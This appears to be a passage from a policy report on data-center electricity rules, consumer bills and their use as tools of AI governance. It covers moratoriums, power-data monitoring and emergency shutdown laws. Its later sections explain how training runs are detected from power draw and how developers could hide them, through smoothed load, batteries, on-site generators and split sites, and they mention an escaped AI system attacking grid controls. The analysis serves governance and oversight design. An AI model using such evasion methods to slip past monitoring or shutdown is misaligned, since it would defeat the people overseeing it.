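The pledge has no binding enforcement, as Power Magazine noted. Energy experts doubted that it would protect consumers from every price increase, according to E&E News' *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. When data centers and homes buy in the same auction, data centers raise the price that homes pay, even if every data center pays its own bill in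 full. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy it in a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

### Whether paying more buys a right to stay on

If a data center keeps the whole pledge, so that no household's bill rises, its owner might argue that it has earned the right to keep running while others lose power. Whether it has depends on what its payments bought.

If a data center paid for a plant that is running that evening, it has a good claim to stay on, because the region has as much power for everyone else as it would have had without the site. Paying a factory to switch off has the same effect, provided the factory truly consents and the cut happens. But if the money only raised the price of existing capacity, or compensated households for higher bills, the region is still short by the site's full draw. Keeping a 100 MW site on then means disconnecting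 25,000 homes whose owners did not agree to it. Neither lower bills in the spring nor a refund makes up for losing power in heat that can kill.

Data center owners have a fair complaint about the price cap, which PJM (2026) set in coordination with the region's governors and FERC to protect consumers, because it also stopped them from bidding more for new supply. At $325 per MW per day, capacity costs a data center with steady demand about $14 per MWh, less than 1% of what its computing is worth, so owners could easily have paid several times as much. However, they can still contract directly with a developer for a new plant. If turbines and grid connections take years to arrive, a higher price today cannot add supply this summer, and a data center that opens before its plant does is relying on other people's supply.

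An owner could also object that nobody accuses wealthier households of queue-jumping when they buy home generators. But a home generator adds power, and a data center does the equivalent when it runs its own generators and leaves the grid's power to others. The pledge's last commitment is a version of this, in which companies promise to make their backup generation available at times of scarcity "whenever possible". The pledge gives signatories no priority over other customers, so a company that paid for all its supply and kept this promise would still be among the first to leave the grid on a hot evening.

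## Siting and interruption rules as tools of AI governance

The rules described so far aim to prevent blackouts and hold down household bills. Some politicians and researchers want to control data centers' electricity to slow or monitor AI development. This is a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs.

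*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the reasons for governing AI through computing power. Training with more computing power makes AI systems more capable, and the chips that supply it are physical goods that governments can identify, count and track, which is easier because the supply chain has a few bottlenecks. Most other inputs, above all skilled people, are much harder to measure. Electricity gives governments another way to find and control the same chips, since a company can't run tens of thousands of them without a substation or a power plant.

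A government can decide whether and where a data center connects to the grid, collect data on its power use, or cut off its power. Each measure has its own supporters, many of whom have reasons other than AI risk.

### Who wants which lever

Limits on siting have the most political support. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, describes the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her office (2026).

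The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes new laws. Those laws would have to, among other things, require federal review of AI products before release, ensure that AI's economic gains reach workers, let affected communities reject new data centers, and ensure that those data centers create union jobs without raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

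The midterm elections gave the idea new momentum. On November 17, current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium that month, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a time-limited moratorium that would let states and utility commissions write protections for residents.

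Opponents of the moratorium include Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from California, who argues in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that regulation cannot stop AI development and that slowing it would let China write the rules. Some people who worry about AI risk also oppose the moratorium. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the moratorium would probably not slow AI much and would tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments.

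Researchers are more likely than politicians to want power data for governing AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and finds that five include monitoring power consumption. The moratorium bill would require the Energy Secretary to report every quarter on each AI data center's energy use, and would let the Secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Hawley's GRID Act, cosponsored by the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would make data centers disclose their present and future utility use, but its purpose is to hold down electricity bills. PJM's registry of large loads would have held similar data for planning and running the grid.

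The clearest proposal for a power to shut down data centers is a British amendment that would let ministers order them to close in an AI emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The government rejected the idea in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model ran elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). A month later, the government proposed its own clause granting broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

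### The debate over pacing

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most of the detailed proposals since then would regulate how companies use their chips and do not depend on electricity rules.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options for pacing AI development. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing to serve outside customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. The government could also bar companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training less than about nine months earlier, or set a ceiling on risk for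 independent assessors to apply. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start pacing almost at once, with outside auditors checking how companies use their chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also supports slowing development but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

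Under either plan, a government could use power data to check what companies report, and cut power to stop a company that refused to comply. To justify a larger role for power rules, supporters have to show that advanced AI needs large and visible amounts of power, and that regulators have the authority to act and can use the rules to distinguish risky AI from other computing. They also have to show that developers cannot escape the rules by moving or generating their own power, and that the benefit exceeds the harm to ordinary users.

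### How much power a large training run needs

Proposed AI rules often measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A 50 MW site has about 35,700 accelerators if each again accounts for 1.4 kW. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another. If the run uses 35% of their rated speed, the site performs 1.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ in about 93 days.

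Newer chips need less time. Suppose each does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and accounts for 2 kW, close to the figures for Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips. The same site can then power only 25,000 accelerators but reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 53 days.

The table uses the same assumptions to show how large a site must be to finish a run in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in four of the proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026).

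| Operations in the run | Who would set a limit there | Site with H100-type chips | Site with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | One proposal (ban) | 0.5 MW | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | One proposal (ban), Anthropic (testing) | 5 MW | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | None of these | 51 MW | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Two proposals (ban) | 514 MW | 294 MW |

FERC's 50 MW definition of a large load covers a site that can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months with older chips, but not a 30 MW site that can do the same with newer ones. A threshold in megawatts would have to fall every few years to keep covering the same runs. It is also of little use for the lowest compute limits, since a site of 3 to 5 MW uses no more power than many ordinary factories.

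Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. One classifier they cite found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, though this is a single study and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 to 14 MW, could pass Anthropic's threshold in about 33 days.

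The task is harder if owners hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think determined owners could conceal sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for.

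The first claim therefore holds for the largest runs by known companies. OpenAI could not hide a 3,200 MW site in Georgia. The claim is weaker for smaller runs and for runs that a company splits between sites. The moratorium bill counts adjoining sites under common control as one, but it would treat two 19 MW campuses in different counties as separate. Sastry and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), many individuals can run it without a large site.

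### Who has the authority

Local governments control land use. At least 100 of them have approved pauses on data centers, and at least 15 states have considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. FERC's October ruling against PJM's plan confirmed that states control the terms of retail power. Congress could impose a national rule.

Authority over siting belongs to bodies that deal with land, prices and reliability. A county board can refuse a substation because of noise, but it has no staff who can judge whether a model trained at the data center it would supply would be dangerous. A court might well overturn a refusal based on that danger.

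Data collection is easier to justify because grid operators need much of the same information as AI regulators. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) recommends that operators set measurable requirements for data centers, including telemetry (automatic reporting of readings from a site's equipment). But a reliability law does not necessarily let a grid operator pass that data to an AI regulator.

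Cutting a data center's power is the hardest AI governance tool to justify under existing law. The Energy Secretary's section 202(c) authority applies to an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, "or other causes". The government could argue that an AI system beyond its developer's control is one of those other causes.

That argument is weak. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here all concern the supply of electricity. Cutting off a site when the grid has plenty of electricity fits poorly with an authority to require delivery. The appeals court's September ruling also limited the section to immediate threats to the grid. An order against an AI system that threatened hospitals or banks, but not the grid, would probably fail.

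A harder case is an AI system that attacks the grid itself, such as software agents running at a 100 MW site that break into the control systems of several utilities. The danger to the grid would be immediate. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, also lets the secretary of energy order emergency measures once the president has declared that a cyberattack threatens the grid. An order to the utility to disconnect that site could plausibly survive a legal challenge. But it would address only the danger to the grid, and the government would need to know which site the agents were running in.

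Texas's rule on disconnecting new sites applies during load shedding, and an interruptible customer has agreed to cuts under named conditions. A utility that cut off such a customer because of what its computers were doing would break the contract. A state commission could try to add AI risk to the terms of service, but its legal task is to set reasonable rates and keep power reliable.

A new statute would solve this, and the British amendment shows what one could contain. Under *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister issuing an order would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used in a data center had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Site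 owners would have to install equipment that makes a shutdown possible, hold regular exercises, and complete a review before restarting. They could also ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

The amendment had support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. A minister could use it only if a system had been compromised, and so could not use it to pace AI development by, for example, stopping a company that was about to train a dangerous model.

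### Telling risky AI from other computing

Regulators can't identify AI data centers by power demand alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power around the clock. A rule for every site above 50 MW would apply to all these kinds of facilities, along with data centers that stream video or process payments.

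The moratorium bill is meant to be more precise. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 MW that is built to supply at least 20 kW to a single server rack or to cool its hardware directly with liquid. Dense racks and liquid cooling suggest that a site is used for AI, and this second test would leave out most older cloud data centers, but it would also cover a supercomputer that models the weather.

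Researchers have had more success with patterns in a site's power draw. During training, thousands of chips compute in step, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, has no fixed rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could find that rhythm in a whole site's power draw. The rhythm drifts as hardware warms up or slows down, so they followed it with a tracking method also used in sonar. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of training runs at a site that had declared only inference, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an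 ordinary billing meter records.

The team then tried eight ways to hide a run. Only one worked, varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An inspector watching 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day, which is manageable.

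In small-scale training, hiding also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If large models needed the same increase, the 93-day run at the 50 MW site would take 6 to 11 months.

These results are promising but come from simulated power data, not readings from a real site with thousands of chips. The meter detects a regular cycle, so other loads with a similar cycle would set it off. Kimpson and colleagues' main results also assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the signal through unchanged, but operators are now installing batteries to smooth out these power swings. A meter on the grid side of such a battery might detect very little. It would have to be installed between the battery and the servers, which requires access to the building.

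Sensors closer to the chips identify workloads more accurately. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Another experiment used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98%, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the hardest workloads were disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 fitted with current sensors. All of these methods need access that an unwilling company would refuse.

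Other signs of training are easier to disguise. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, its power draw swung by tens of megawatts as chips started and stopped together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think a developer could probably disguise such swings at little cost, for example by adding servers to the job gradually.

Even a perfect training detector would not catch a company running a dangerous system that it had already trained. Lifland and colleagues' simplest option requires companies to use their chips for outside customers. A power meter could help check that a site was doing no training, but it could not distinguish a customer's request from the work of a company's own agents writing code for the next model. An auditor with access to the company's records could make that distinction.

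### Moving away or generating power on site

Developers can easily avoid local limits by building elsewhere. AI Now reports that a data center project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people. Developers can also avoid national limits by building in nearby countries. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but construction continued in the region, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

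Singapore is a poor guide to a US moratorium, however, because it is a small city-state with plenty of land just across the border, while the United States has far more data center capacity to replace. Asterisk also cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. That 2.3 GW increase is less than OpenAI plans to use at its one site in Georgia. Developers would move some projects abroad, but for a few years they would struggle to find enough power and buildings to move them all.

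The moratorium bill is meant to close this route by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The ban would cover most of the world, including close allies. Because Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips, it would also have to cover goods made abroad, as some existing US chip controls do. Asterisk warns that if construction did move overseas, the United States would lose the influence it gains from hosting the sites.

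Even if a construction moratorium pushes no data centers abroad, AI companies can still gain computing capacity each year. In the example above, replacing older chips with newer ones at the same 50 MW site raises its computing output by 75%. The bill also bans "upgrading" existing sites, and its definition of a data center includes server racks. If a court interpreted these provisions to cover new chips in old buildings, the moratorium would limit computing growth much more. It would also stop a hospital group's cloud provider from replacing worn-out servers in a building that met the definition.

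A data center with its own gas plant needs no grid connection, so rules on grid connections would not cover it, and a utility cannot shut it down by cutting its power. The moratorium would still apply because it covers construction. The GRID Act would make such sites more common by requiring data centers to have their own power source.

Sites on the grid can also keep running through a power cut by switching to their generators. At a site with enough stored fuel, a dangerous system could run for a day or more after the government ordered its electricity cut off, unless the order also covered the generators. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that someone can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point, but that point has to be inside the site, between the generators and the chips.

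*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward if an AI system is confined to data centers. If the system has spread to other computers, shutting down parts of the electrical grid is one possible last resort, but it is unclear whether that would work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also counts power generation and distribution among the infrastructure that an escaped system would need. But Stone and colleagues' simulation of Phoenix suggests that a long blackout in extreme heat could kill thousands of people.

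### What the benefit would be

Cutting power to data centers during grid shortages would do little to slow AI, though some supporters may hope it will and some companies may fear it. A site that loses all power for 50 hours a year loses 0.6% of its running time. A 93-day training run would finish about half a day late if those hours fell evenly over the year, or two days late if all 50 fell during the run.

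The effect on a company's progress is just as small. If its total computing doubled every year, losing 0.6% of it would set the company back three days. The delay would probably be shorter, because software can protect the most important jobs, as it did in the London trial, and a site that switched to generators would lose no computing.

To cut a data center's running time by a tenth, regulators would have to shut it down for 876 hours a year, or more than five weeks. No grid needs that much interruption, so regulators could not defend the rule as a reliability measure.

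Siting limits would reduce data centers' electricity use far more than interruption rules. In Smith and colleagues' central projection, US data center use grows by about 76 TWh each year, to 649 TWh in 2030. A moratorium that delayed one year's growth would reduce annual use by about 76 TWh while it lasted. Fifty hours of interruption at every US data center in 2030 would reduce use by less than 4 TWh. This comparison covers all data centers, not only those for AI, and ignores the gains from newer chips.

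The case for a moratorium on AI grounds is at best unproven. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on how people use the time. A pause in construction doesn't itself make any model safer, but it might help indirectly, because companies that want to build would have a strong reason to accept the federal review the bill demands. Amodei argues that delay would postpone great benefits and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and Liccardo makes the same point about China. How much weight these objections deserve depends on how large the risk from AI is, which experts disagree about widely, and on whether other countries would slow down too.

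An emergency shutdown is easier to justify because the government would use it rarely. Turning off 1,000 MW of AI computing for 30 days would cost about $1.3 billion in chip rent, at $1,800 per MWh. The shutdown would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.13 percentage points. The true cost could be several times higher, since chip rent leaves out users' losses. Most of these losses would fall on people who rely on other systems at the site, such as patients whose records are kept there, so the law should let owners keep those systems running separately.

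### One rule with two purposes

Combining electricity and AI risk in one rule attracts more supporters, but they want different things. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of rising costs, a strained grid and pollution, according to the Times Republican. Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) that Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff would not comment on Sanders's idea of halting AI technology. Representative Ro Khanna told Axios that a pause should cover data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Such a pause would do almost nothing about AI risk.

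If companies built clean power plants to address the complaints about bills and pollution, many of these supporters would have no reason left to back a pause, though the risk from AI would be unchanged. Conversely, the moratorium in the Sanders bill lasts until every condition is met, so it would continue even after Congress passed a strong AI safety law if the rules on union jobs were still missing.

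Grid reliability and AI governance also call for different equipment. Grid operators want data centers to smooth their power draw, run generators in emergencies, and bring their own supply. These measures make AI harder to control through electricity, because smoothing hides the signs of training and on-site power keeps a data center running when grid power is cut. A regulator who relied on power rules to control AI would have reason to oppose improvements that help prevent blackouts.

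Using grid rules to govern AI would also weaken the trust that grid operators depend on. They need honest forecasts from large sites. A company that expected an AI regulator to use those forecasts against it might understate its plans, and PJM could then buy too little supply. Dispatchers also need sites to cut load within minutes of an order, and companies comply that quickly because everybody assumes the order is about the grid. If an Energy Secretary even once used a hot evening as a pretext to stop a training run, companies would start consulting their lawyers before complying.

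Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 framework covers both frontier models and data centers in one package of proposals, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Even if grid and AI rules remain separate, the switch that Texas requires at new sites for load shedding could also disconnect a site under an AI law. That law would have to cover the site's generators too, and name its own trigger, its own official and a court where the owner could appeal.
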